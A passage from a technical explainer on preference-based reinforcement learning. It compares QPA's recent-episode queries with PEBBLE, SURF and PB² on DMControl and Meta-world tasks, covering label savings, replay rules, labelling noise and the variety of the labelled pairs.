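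Changing the size of the labeling sessions during training seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues tested two schedules for PEBBLE with the same total number of labels. One gave more labels early in training, starting with a session twice the usual size, and the other gave more labels late, starting with a session half the usual size. Neither made a large improvement in most environments.

### Old labels stay in the training data

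QPA applies the limit of N episodes only to new queries. Labelled pairs stay in the preference buffer, so the reward model always trains on a mixture of recent and old comparisons. In Walker-walk, the latest session accounts for half of the comparisons after the second session, but only 10% after the tenth.

Keeping the old comparisons makes sense if the main problem is missing data, since throwing away 90 of 100 would leave the reward model with little to learn from. Keeping them can do harm if the reward model is too simple.

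The straight-line reward model from the previous section shows how serious the harm can be. The true reward is $4a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = 2$. Suppose the policy's actions centre on 0.5 at the first session and move by 0.5 towards higher scores before each later one. The line trains on equal amounts of data from every session so far. When the policy's centre is $c$, the average action in all the data is $(0.5 + c)/2$, and the fitted slope is

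$$4 - 2 \cdot \frac{0.5 + c}{2} = 3.5 - c$$

At the true optimum of 2, the slope is still +1.5, so the policy moves past it. The slope reaches zero only at 3.5, where the average true reward has fallen back to its starting value of 1.67. A line fitted only to the latest session's data would have a slope of zero at 2. Recent queries help here, but they can't keep the policy at the optimum while the old data has its full weight.

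Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line. The ones in B-Pref have three layers of 256 units, and 100 comparisons are few for a network of that size, so missing data is probably the greater problem in Walker-walk. Hu and colleagues didn't test a limit on the preference buffer, so it isn't clear whether dropping old labels would improve QPA.

Old labels can also influence the reward model out of proportion to their number. QPA continues training the same reward model after each session instead of starting again from random weights. If every round of training has the same length and draws comparisons evenly, a particular comparison from the first session is half as likely to be drawn after the second session as after the first, and a tenth as likely after the tenth. Over the whole run, a comparison from the first session is drawn about 29 times as often as one from the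 last. A reward model could also memorise its first few comparisons before it trains on any later ones.

*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies overfitting to early feedback as a problem for methods that label only current behaviour. Its method, PoLiCER, resets the reward model and its critic during training, using the critic's outputs to decide when. The reward model can then relearn from the comparisons without its earlier overfitting, and no labels need to be discarded.

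### Shortened copies of each comparison

To get more training data from each label, QPA cuts shorter segments out of the labelled ones. From a pair of 50-step segments, it takes one stretch from each, both the same length of between 35 and 45 steps, and gives the new pair the original label. It does this 20 times for each comparison, with random lengths and starting points. The idea comes from SURF, an earlier extension of PEBBLE. SURF's released code makes only one shorter pair per comparison.

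Training on the copies teaches the reward model that trimming the ends of a segment should seldom change which segment is better. This makes it harder for the model to fit a label using a single odd step at the start or end. But 20 copies contain far less information than 20 new labels, since any two 35-step stretches of the same 50-step segment share at least 20 steps.

Some copies also have the wrong label. Suppose one walker earns 0.8 per step for 40 steps, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10, for a total of 32. Another earns a steady 0.7 per step and totals 35, so the teacher prefers it. If both episodes are cut to 40 steps, the steady walker always totals 28, while the other totals 32 when the cut removes the whole fall. The fallen walker's stretch is better for five of the 11 possible starting points, but it is still labeled as worse in those copies. Such mistakes are most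 likely when the original totals are close or when one brief event decides the comparison.

Hu and colleagues tried 0, 10, 20 and 100 copies on locomotion tasks. QPA did well at every setting, and 20 was generally a good choice, but more copies didn't reliably give better policies. When they added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time, the copies helped in most cases. A developer can therefore leave them out of a first version, especially when the behaviour that matters is a short event such as a fall or a collision.

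### Recomputing the stored rewards

After each round of reward training, PEBBLE and QPA replace every reward in the replay buffer. Otherwise, the critic would learn from several reward models at once. Even two reward models that rank every pair correctly can give different scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities when every step's score shifts by the same amount. Suppose a new model scores everything 0.2 higher than the old one, and half of the buffer keeps the old scores. The critic's average reward is then 0.1 lower than it would be under the new model alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, this can lower its long-run estimates by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The error is also uneven, because old scores are more common in states the policy visited long ago, so the critic could favour one action over another only because of when each was last tried.

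Pre-training makes the mismatch worse because the rewards stored during that phase measure how unfamiliar a state was, regardless of the labeller's preferences. Recomputing replaces those rewards with scores for the task, so the exploratory episodes become useful training data.

Recomputing the rewards takes little extra computation in these experiments. If Walker-walk has sessions at steps 10,000, 30,000 and so on up to 190,000, the reward model scores one million stored transitions in total. Over the same period, SAC makes about 180,000 updates on batches of 1,024, which process about 184 million transitions. Recomputing adds about 0.5% to that count. With a much larger reward model, the extra computation could be significant.

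After the rewards change, the critic's weights still reflect the old ones, so it has to relearn its long-run estimates from the new rewards.

### Half of each batch from recent episodes

The bound in the previous section separates two errors in the policy's estimated long-run reward: $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which comes from the reward model, and $\alpha$, which comes from the critic. Labelling recent segments can reduce $\varepsilon$ in the states the current policy visits. The critic can still be wrong there, so Hu and colleagues also changed how SAC draws its training data to reduce $\alpha$. They call this hybrid experience replay.

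Ordinary SAC draws evenly from the whole replay buffer, so the share of recent experience shrinks as the run goes on. After 100 episodes, the last ten make up 10% of the buffer and about 102 of the 1,024 transitions in a batch. Hybrid replay draws 512 transitions from the last ten episodes and 512 from the whole buffer. About 51 of the second 512 are also recent, so recent transitions make up about 563 of the batch, or 55%. Each recent transition is 11 times as likely to appear in a batch as each older one.

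The critic then trains more on the policy's current behaviour, for which the reward model has just received labels. The other half of the batch keeps the critic accurate on earlier behaviour that the policy might return to. It also guards against overfitting, since the recent half alone samples each transition about 512 times before its episode leaves the ten-episode buffer.

Hu and colleagues compared recent shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. (The paper misprints the zero setting as 0.8 at one point.) A share of 0, which is ordinary replay, gave worse results than the other two, which performed about equally well, so the exact share seems to matter less than having some extra recent data. They didn't test a share of 1, which would discard the main advantage of a replay buffer.

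Hybrid replay sometimes gave slightly better policies even without recent queries. Hu and colleagues suggest that recent experience can help SAC by itself. Part of QPA's advantage over PEBBLE may therefore be unrelated to labels, and a developer who adopts only the recent queries may not get the full gain.

After the last labelling session, QPA goes back to sampling whole batches uniformly from the replay buffer. The paper gives no reason, but a likely one is that recent episodes no longer have recent labels. The policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model may score the newest episodes least reliably. Sampling those episodes more often would then train the critic most heavily on the least reliable scores. The rewards have also stopped changing, so the critic has less to adjust to.

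In some of the Quadruped experiments, the policy stopped improving in the later stages, after labelling had ended. The policy may have started behaving in ways the labels didn't cover, or the cause may be the replay rule, which changed when labelling stopped. These runs can't separate the two explanations. A developer who sees the same pattern can test them by continuing hybrid replay for a while in one run and continuing labelling in another.

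### Choosing the number of episodes

Hu and colleagues tested query buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes. QPA worked well with all three on most of the locomotion tasks, particularly with the smaller buffers. They recommend 10. In Quadruped-run, 50 episodes gave no improvement, which they attribute to the buffer holding behaviour from policies too different from the current one. Going below 10 didn't always help much either. They suggest that segments from a very small buffer tend to resemble each other, so comparing them gives the reward model less information.

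This is fairly weak evidence for a precise value of N. The paper presents the results as learning curves averaged over five runs and gives no final scores for them. In QPA, N also determines which episodes supply the recent half of each SAC batch. A run with N = 50 therefore gives both the labeller and the critic older data, and the test doesn't show which change mattered. Developers can test the two effects separately by using two buffers and changing the length of one at a time.

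The clearest sign that the query buffer is too long is that, in the likelihood check from the previous section, the chosen segments are much less likely under the current policy than segments from the latest episode. Labellers may also notice that they keep judging a kind of fall that the policy no longer produces. Another sign is that the reward model ranks held-out pairs from the older end of the buffer well but ranks pairs from the newest episode badly.

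When the buffer is too short, labellers see pairs of segments that are hard to tell apart, so they declare more ties, skip more pairs and disagree more often. For scripted teachers, Lee and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the total rewards of its two segments differ by less than 10% of the average reward for a segment of that length. If the policy earns 400 over a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step segment earns 20, and a difference below 2 counts as a tie. A developer can count such ties for several values of N on stored episodes before paying for any human labels. It's better to draw a few hundred pairs, since ten are too few to estimate the rate.

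Pairs labeled as ties can still be useful. When Lee and colleagues selected the pairs the reward model was least sure about, the teacher declared more ties than with other selection rules, but the policies still did better. A rise in ties is therefore a reason to inspect the pairs, but a reason to lengthen the buffer only if the clips are near-duplicates.

A short buffer can also produce a reward model that is accurate on little beyond the policy's current behaviour. Heo and colleagues warn that labelling only behaviour close to the current policy can make guidance too local and inflate estimates of long-run reward. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise earlier methods for neglecting how little behaviour the labelled comparisons cover. The symptom is that the learned score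 jumps when the policy tries something new, but an independent judge sees no improvement. A buffer that is too long can cause the same symptom, so the likelihood check is needed to tell which problem is present. If the labelled segments are already typical of the current policy, shortening the buffer won't help.

The best N can change during a run because the number of episodes is only a rough measure of how much the policy has changed. PoLiCER instead chooses queries by their likelihood under the current policy, so it can accept an old segment if the policy would still act that way and reject a recent one if it wouldn't. However, the likelihood check doesn't detect whether the policy still reaches the states in a segment. A combined method would address this by limiting the query buffer to a few dozen episodes and preferring the segments in it that the current policy would be most likely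 to produce.

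## What recent episodes save in labels, environment steps and compute

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and three robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark. The experiments date from 2023 and a 2024 revision of the paper. On each task, every method that learned from preferences received the same number of comparisons on the same schedule from an error-free scripted teacher. Each method had five runs.

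### Scores with equal numbers of labels

The main baselines were PEBBLE and SURF. SURF extends PEBBLE by using the reward model to label extra pairs when it gives one segment at least a 99% probability of being better. SAC trained on the true reward, which needs no labels, served as a reference. The table gives averages and standard deviations. Locomotion scores are the true reward per episode, and robot-arm scores are the percentage of successful attempts.

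| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 | 812 ± 60 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
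| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 647 ± 65 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 660 ± 129 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
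| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row and on two tasks the table omits, Walker-run and Quadruped-walk. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, it closed about three-quarters of the gap between PEBBLE and SAC.

Five runs are few when scores vary this much. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, QPA beats PEBBLE by 414 points with a 95% margin of error of roughly 240, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. By the same calculation, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is clear in five of the paper's 12 locomotion comparisons: all three on Walker-walk, and the one with the fewest labels on each of Cheetah-run and Quadruped-run. None of the 12 comparisons with SURF shows a clear difference on its own.

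QPA's consistent lead over SURF is better evidence than most of the gaps on individual tasks. QPA came out ahead on all nine tasks, which would happen about once in 500 attempts if the two methods were equally good.

### From scores to labels saved

Comparing QPA's scores with PEBBLE's at larger label budgets gives an estimate of how many labels QPA saves. On Walker-walk, QPA scored 672 with 60 labels and PEBBLE scored 571 with 150, so QPA did better with 60% fewer labels. On Cheetah-run, QPA with 60 labels (529) matched PEBBLE with 100 (521), and on Quadruped-run, QPA with 600 (404) roughly matched PEBBLE with 1,000 (410). QPA saved about 40% of the labels on each of these two tasks.

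QPA's label savings over SURF are smaller. Linear interpolation between SURF's Walker-walk scores at 100 and 150 labels suggests that SURF would need about 114 labels to match QPA with 60, and about 144 to match QPA with 100. QPA therefore saves about 47% of the labels at the lower score and 31% at the higher one. With 150 labels each, the two methods' scores differ by only 32 points. On Quadruped-run, the same interpolation gives a saving of about 32%.

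These percentages are rough. On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE scored slightly lower with 140 labels than with 100, probably because of noise. QPA did no better with 140 either, so a developer who had already bought 100 labels would have had little reason to buy more.

The savings are also small in absolute terms. Christiano and colleagues' labellers made about 1,000 comparisons an hour. At that rate, needing 40 fewer comparisons on Cheetah-run saves about 2.4 minutes, and needing 400 fewer on Quadruped-run saves about 24 minutes. The method is worth more when each comparison needs a specialist or a long clip, but none of these tasks tested that.

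### Where the gain is small or absent

On the robot-arm tasks, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is only 5 to 7 percentage points, while the margins of error are roughly 50 to 70 points. The margins are so wide because runs tend to either learn the task or fail completely. PEBBLE's result on Door-open is 79.6% with a standard deviation of 39.8, which is what four runs at 99.5% and one at zero would give. If the fifth run had also succeeded, PEBBLE's average would have been higher than QPA's.

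QPA may still have been more reliable on that task, since its standard deviation of 15 is too small for any of its five runs to have failed completely. But one fewer failure in five runs is weak evidence, and QPA's results on the other two arm tasks varied as much as PEBBLE's.

On Humanoid-stand, fresh queries didn't make up for a severe shortage of labels. With 5,000 labels, none of the three methods learned to stand. With 10,000, QPA reached 93% of SAC's score, and its runs varied much less than PEBBLE's. A developer who sees no progress on a hard task may therefore need more labels before the choice of query buffer makes any difference.

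### How much comes from recent queries alone

The scores in the table are for the full QPA method, which also changes SAC's replay and trains the reward model on shortened copies of each comparison. Hu and colleagues ran several tests to measure how much the recent queries contribute.

Adding recent-episode selection alone to PEBBLE improved the policy considerably on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. This test is the most direct evidence for the method, but it covers only tasks with 100 labels, and the paper gives learning curves without final scores. The test may also have replaced PEBBLE's disagreement rule with random selection, but that is unlikely to explain the improvement, since earlier work had found that elaborate rules often barely beat random choice from the archive.

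Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) adjusts its reward model according to how well the critic trained on that reward predicts the labelled preferences. QPA did better than MRN on most of the locomotion tasks, and selecting queries from recent episodes also improved MRN itself, so the benefit isn't specific to PEBBLE.

When Hu and colleagues built QPA from PEBBLE one part at a time, recent queries helped, but the full gain also required extra replay of recent data. Shortening the query buffer is still worth trying first because it takes almost no work.

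### A test with human labels

Hu and colleagues also compared QPA and PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 comparisons labelled by two people, and QPA again learned notably better. Because the two labellers could contradict each other, this is some evidence that QPA tolerates ordinary human inconsistency.

The test was small, and QPA already did well on this task with a scripted teacher. The labellers also wrote the paper, which doesn't mention hiding from them which method had produced the clips. They could skip pairs they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100 labels. If they skipped one pair in five, they watched 125 pairs to produce 100 labels. Recent clips may look more alike than clips from a long archive, so counting only labels could understate how much of a labeller's time QPA uses. Developers who use human labellers to compare query buffers should record labelling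 time as well as the number of labels.

The human labels also produced more natural movement. The scripted teacher rewarded only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah that lay back and slid forwards a little above one that stood still. Policies trained on its labels were often more aggressive and sometimes rolled over. The human labellers avoided this by also judging posture. A score based on forward speed can therefore understate the benefit of human labels.

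### Environment steps

The learning curves compare the off-policy methods after the same number of environment steps, so QPA's higher scores also show better sample efficiency. The paper doesn't calculate how many steps QPA saves, which would depend on the target score, as the label savings do.

On-policy learning also provides fresh queries, but Hu and colleagues argue that it takes far too many steps. They name preference-based PPO as one of their baselines but leave it out of their table of scores. Lee and colleagues give better evidence in B-Pref, where they measured PEBBLE's lead over PPO across ten runs and at convergence, when further training no longer helped much. Slow learning therefore doesn't fully explain PPO's lower scores, so a developer with a fast simulator shouldn't assume that unlimited steps would make it competitive.

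QPA sometimes learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues first saw this early in training on Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, before QPA's labels ran out and its progress stalled. When they gave QPA more labels and spread them over the whole run, it often learned faster than SAC, and on Quadruped-run it also reached higher scores.

Their explanation is that the learned reward contains information about the longer term. Suppose a robot has to shift its weight before it can take a fast step. The true reward depends only on speed, so SAC's critic has to learn that shifting weight leads to reward later. A labeller judges all 50 steps of a segment together and tends to prefer segments that contain both movements. The reward model can then learn to give the weight shift itself a high score, so the policy is rewarded for it immediately.

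This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that QPA replays more recent data, which can help by itself. Hu and colleagues didn't train SAC on the true reward with the same replay rule, which would have been the fair test. Differences in reward scale could also matter, since they affect how strongly SAC favours unpredictable actions. The higher final score on Quadruped-run is also uncertain, because SAC's runs varied widely there.

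A learned reward that speeds up training could also teach the wrong behaviour. If the weight shift earned a high score by itself, a policy might keep rocking from side to side without stepping. Fresh comparisons would let a labeller correct this.

### Compute

Hu and colleagues give no running times, but their settings allow an estimate. Each pass over the data takes about five times as much compute for QPA's reward training as for PEBBLE's, even though QPA has one reward model and PEBBLE has three. For each comparison, PEBBLE's three models each score two 50-step segments, which makes 300 step evaluations. QPA's single model scores 20 shortened copies of the pair, with an average of 40 steps in each segment, which makes 1,600. Without the copies, QPA would need 100 evaluations, a third as many as PEBBLE.

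The difference hardly matters in Walker-walk because training the policy takes far more compute than training the reward model. Over ten sessions, the reward model trains on 10 comparisons, then 20, and so on up to 100, for a total of 550. With 50 passes per session, QPA would process 44 million steps. By the last session, SAC has processed about 184 million transitions through at least two networks, each about eight times the size of the reward model. Reward training would add less than 2% to SAC's compute.

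PEBBLE also has to score a large pool of candidate pairs with all three models before choosing which ones to label, and recomputing the stored rewards would take three times as much compute with three models as with one. Both steps add little compute here as well. For a given number of environment steps, the two methods should therefore need about the same compute, even though QPA scores better. The experiments also need little compute by current standards. Lee and colleagues ran theirs on a single 2017-era graphics card with eight processor cores.

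With a reward model the size of a language model, these memory and compute requirements would no longer be small. Three models would need about three times the memory and training compute of one, which is why Hu and colleagues chose a method that works with a single model. But training on 20 copies of every comparison would add more compute than using a single model saves, so a developer with a large reward model should leave the copies out. The developer could also avoid rescoring a long replay buffer after every session by scoring each transition only when SAC draws it for a batch. This saves compute only if SAC draws fewer transitions between sessions than the buffer holds.

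### Reruns by other groups

Three papers from 2025 reran QPA as a baseline for their own methods, with less favourable results. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with PEBBLE on six Meta-world tasks, with five runs for each. It used 250 labels on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two, far fewer than Hu and colleagues used for their arm tasks. QPA's average success rate was slightly lower than PEBBLE's after 500,000 steps, at 45% against 48%, and both averaged 53% after a million.

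The averages hide large differences between tasks. QPA scored 80% against 42% at pressing a handle, but 26% against 60% at closing a window. With five runs, one complete failure lowers a task's average by up to 20 points, so some of these differences are probably luck. Overall, the results agree with the small and uncertain gains that Hu and colleagues found on robot-arm tasks.

Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for four tasks and tested them on a physical arm, where each method got 20 attempts at each task. QPA succeeded in 39 of its 80 attempts and PEBBLE in 27. Most of the difference came from closing a door, where QPA succeeded 19 times and PEBBLE 9. The test used only the best policy from each method's runs, so it doesn't show how a typical policy would do.

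*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested QPA without the shortened copies on Meta-world, DMControl and one other robot-arm task. It shares an author with the QPA paper, so the test isn't fully independent. STAIR's own method, which compares segments from similar stages of a task, did better than QPA on all the multi-stage arm tasks and about as well on locomotion. The locomotion tests used far more labels than the original ones (1,000 instead of 100 on Walker-run), so they don't test QPA with few labels, where its advantage should be greatest.

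The reruns also show how much results for the same baseline can vary between groups. PEBBLE opened a door in 60% of attempts with 1,000 labels in Ni and colleagues' experiments, but in only 29% with 2,000 labels in Luan and colleagues' experiments, which used different settings. Since the settings can change PEBBLE's success rate by about 30 points, a developer can conclude very little from a 5-point lead for QPA on Meta-world.

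*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tested QPA with very few labels on a plane much like the one Hu and colleagues used to introduce the method. QPA scored worse than PEBBLE with 4, 6 and 8 labels and better only with 10, though its results varied widely and the segments were longer than in the original test. In a maze, QPA again did worse with 8 and 12 labels but did better with 16 and 20. Recent queries may therefore help only once the policy has roughly learned the task, because until then labelling its latest behaviour can be as unhelpful as labelling its oldest.

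They also ran locomotion tasks ten times each with a less reliable teacher, which chose at random whenever the true rewards of two segments differed by less than 10% of the larger one. With this teacher, QPA scored about 400 on Walker-walk and PEBBLE about 350, compared with 803 and 389 with the perfect teacher in Hu and colleagues' experiments. QPA's lead was about 50 points instead of 414, though the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

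Recent queries are probably more vulnerable to this kind of error because they compare similar behaviour. Two clips from the latest episodes might have true rewards of 40 and 43, which are close enough that this teacher would guess which clip is better. A much earlier clip might have a reward of 20, and the teacher would never confuse it with either. Other mistakes hurt QPA too. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, its success rate fell sharply on both tasks they tried.

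Letting labellers declare a tie should prevent some of this damage. On Quadruped-walk, Lee and colleagues got better results from a teacher that declared ties than from one that always picked a winner correctly. A developer who shows people recent clips should include "equally good" as an answer.

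## How to keep enough variety in the labelled pairs

Labelling only recent episodes keeps the labels relevant to the current policy but makes the pairs less varied. Segments from one policy tend to look alike, so the reward model learns less from each label and labellers make more mistakes. Behaviour the policy hasn't tried gets no labels. Several research groups report better policies from more varied pairs, whereas Hu and colleagues got worse policies when they added variety from the archive. These results are compatible because the groups got their variety in different ways and tested it under different conditions.

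### How much one comparison teaches

Suppose the reward depends on one feature of a segment, such as the distance a robot covers, and the reward model has to learn that feature's weight $w$. If two segments differ by $x$ in the feature, the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the one with more of it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines $w$. The logarithm of the label's probability has a slope of $(y - p)x$ with respect to $w$, where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose the segment with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. The information is the average square of that slope:

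$$I = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

The table gives its value when the true weight is 1.

| Difference x | Probability p | Information per comparison | Comparisons that match 100 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.059 | 335 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 100 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 45 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 118 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 4,300 |

A comparison at $x = 1$ carries about 79 times as much information as one at $x = 0.1$. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.23 at $x = 1$ and 2 at $x = 0.1$. With a standard error of 2, the reward model can't reliably learn even whether the feature is good or bad.

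Very unequal pairs also give little information, because the labeller's answer is almost certain in advance. For large $x$, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-x}$, so the information falls exponentially. The same exponential appears in research on language models, where the number of samples existing methods need can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses this problem. Shen, Sun and Ton, in *Active Reward Modeling*, recommend comparisons that cover a wide range of responses and have moderate differences in reward. In the table, any difference between 1 and about 4.7 gives at least 45% of the maximum information.

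Similar quality is less of a problem than similar behaviour. Suppose one walker scores 3 units higher on distance, the other scores 3 units higher on staying upright, and both features have a weight of 1. The labeller is equally likely to choose either, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If one weight is already known, the comparison carries 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 units of information about the other, which is 11 times as much as the pair at $x = 1$. PEBBLE's default rule selects pairs with predictions near an even split, which can include pairs like this. However, two near-copies of the same behaviour also produce an even split, and the rule ranks them just as highly.

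All of this assumes that labellers make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. An error-free scripted teacher ranks a pair correctly even when their rewards differ by only 0.1, but a Bradley-Terry labeller does so only 52.5% of the time. Experiments with error-free teachers therefore understate the harm from using similar pairs.

### Mistakes on similar pairs

Driss and colleagues measured this drawback using their teacher that guesses on close pairs. They set the threshold for guessing at 0 (no guessing), 0.05 or 0.1 of the larger true reward.

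A threshold of 0.1 can make a large share of the labels wrong once a policy becomes consistent. Suppose a walker has learned a steady gait, and the true rewards of its 50-step segments follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2. About 86% of random pairs then fall within the threshold, so the teacher guesses on them. Half of these guesses are wrong, which makes about 43% of all labels wrong. If the segments varied more, with a standard deviation of 6, the teacher would guess on 38% of pairs and mislabel 19%. The problem tends to grow during training, because the threshold rises with the reward while a policy's segments usually become more alike.

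Driss and colleagues say that their teacher follows one in B-Pref, but Lee and colleagues' B-Pref teacher declares a tie on close pairs instead of guessing. A tie correctly trains the reward model to give the two segments similar totals. A guess trains it to rate one segment higher, and it may then attach a high score to some irrelevant difference. So the experiments with random guesses are a harsh test for recent pairs.

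### Behaviour that no pair contains

More labels can't teach the reward model about a feature that never varies. If a policy always lifts its feet to the same height, every recent pair shows steps of equal height, so the labels give no information about whether higher steps would be better. The reward model still scores higher steps, but only by extrapolation. If that score is too low, the policy avoids higher steps, and labellers never see them to correct it.

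Driss and colleagues show a policy getting stuck this way in a maze task. Their own method and QPA started from the same four labels and learned similar reward models, both of which favoured the upper-left part of the maze. With 20 labels, QPA's policy still stayed in that area, although there was a better route elsewhere. All of its recent segments came from roughly the same area, so comparing them could not reveal the better route. The example illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

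### The case for labelling only recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues tested the most obvious way to add variety by drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's pairs at random from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes, as usual. In Walker-walk, where each session has ten pairs, that meant drawing two or five from the whole buffer. Both versions gave worse policies on the locomotion tasks.

The result makes sense because most of the behaviour in a single improving policy's buffer comes from earlier and usually worse versions of it. In a labelling session at step 100,000, half of the segments in the buffer are more than 50,000 steps old, and some come from the initial exploration, when the policy had no task. Hu and colleagues point out that finding unusually good behaviour there therefore depends on luck. Pairs drawn from the whole buffer are varied, but in most of them the labeller sees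 mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

The test doesn't establish whether old pairs are harmful or only useless. If the reward model learned nothing from them, a 50% share would be like running QPA with half as many labels, which would also lower its score. Hu and colleagues give learning curves without final scores, so a reader can't calculate which explanation fits better. Their teacher also made no mistakes, which removed one of the main reasons to want more varied pairs.

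They also argue that exploring with actions, where the policy tries something new in the environment, is separate from exploring with queries, where a developer shows labellers behaviour from outside the policy's current range. QPA relies on actions, because SAC's bonus for unpredictability keeps the policy trying variations, which labellers can judge at the next session. QPA performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed the bonus, so the policy's own randomness appears to supply some of the variety the reward model needs.

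This argument is convincing when small variations can gradually lead to better behaviour. But this kind of randomness mostly produces variations on one route or gait. A policy may never discover how to go around a wall, or switch from dragging an object to lifting it.

### Training several policies

Driss and colleagues propose PB², which adds variety by training three policies at once with a shared reward model. They call QPA purely exploitative, meaning that it refines judgements of behaviour it already favours. Like QPA, PB² draws its pairs from recent episodes, but those episodes come from all three policies.

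One policy, the anchor, tries only to maximise the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for behaving distinctively. To calculate it, another network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i \mid s)$ that policy $i$ produced it. The bonus is

$$\lambda \left[\, \ln q(i \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \,\right]$$

The bonus is zero if the discriminator can't distinguish the policies ($q = 1/3$), and $\lambda \ln 3$ if it identifies policy $i$ with certainty. With the locomotion setting of $\lambda = 0.25$, this is about 0.27 per step, compared with learned rewards between −1 and 1. The program also normalises and clips the bonus, so the actual amount can differ.

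Two other rules stop the policies from becoming different but useless. A policy receives the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's. After each labelling session, PB² copies the anchor's networks to the other two policies and switches off the bonus for about 5,000 steps, so that all three can adapt to the new reward model before they separate again.

The 90% rule fails when returns are negative. If the anchor's return is −100, the threshold is −90, and a policy as good as the anchor doesn't qualify. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so returns can be negative even when the policies behave well. A developer can avoid the problem by allowing the other policies' returns to fall up to a fixed amount below the anchor's.

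If the program draws segments evenly from the three policies, two-thirds of the pairs compare different policies. Only one pair in nine compares two anchor segments, though five in nine include at least one anchor segment. PB² therefore loses some detail about the anchor's behaviour but gets pairs whose segments are easier to tell apart.

### How PB² performed

With the error-free teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on the locomotion tasks. When the teacher guessed on close pairs, with a threshold of 0.1, PB² scored about 750 on Walker-walk and QPA scored about 400. PB² also performed better on Quadruped-walk. Since the methods differed mainly when the teacher guessed, the experiment supports the claim that distinct policies reduce labelling mistakes.

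The navigation tests used far fewer labels. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open plane | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open plane | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open plane | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
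| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² had a higher average than QPA at six of the eight label budgets, but the runs varied so much that none of these leads exceeds its 95% margin of error. PEBBLE also came close to PB² at several budgets, so part of PB²'s advantage on the plane comes from QPA doing unusually badly with few labels. The results also don't fit the paper's claim that the 90% rule guarantees PB² will do at least as well as a single policy, because QPA did better with 10 labels on the plane and with 8 in the maze. PB²'s three policies all depend on one reward model, and spreading very few labels across them can make that model worse.

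Training several policies without the bonus didn't produce enough variety. Driss and colleagues tested a version in which each policy had its own reward model from an ensemble and there was no discriminator. The reward models were very similar, the policies followed overlapping routes, and the method performed much like QPA. Ordinary ensembles therefore can't be relied on to produce varied behaviour by themselves.

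Three or four policies worked best on Walker-walk with ten pairs per session. Two policies produced trajectories that were too similar, and five spread the labels too thinly. A bonus weight of 0.25 worked better than 0 or 1.

The extra policies take about three times as much compute to train as one policy. In the pseudocode, every policy takes an action at each environment step, so PB² would also use three times as many steps as QPA if the learning curves count steps per policy. The paper doesn't make clear how it counts them. The extra steps would matter little in a fast simulator but could rule out the method on a physical robot.

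### Exploring just beyond the labelled behaviour

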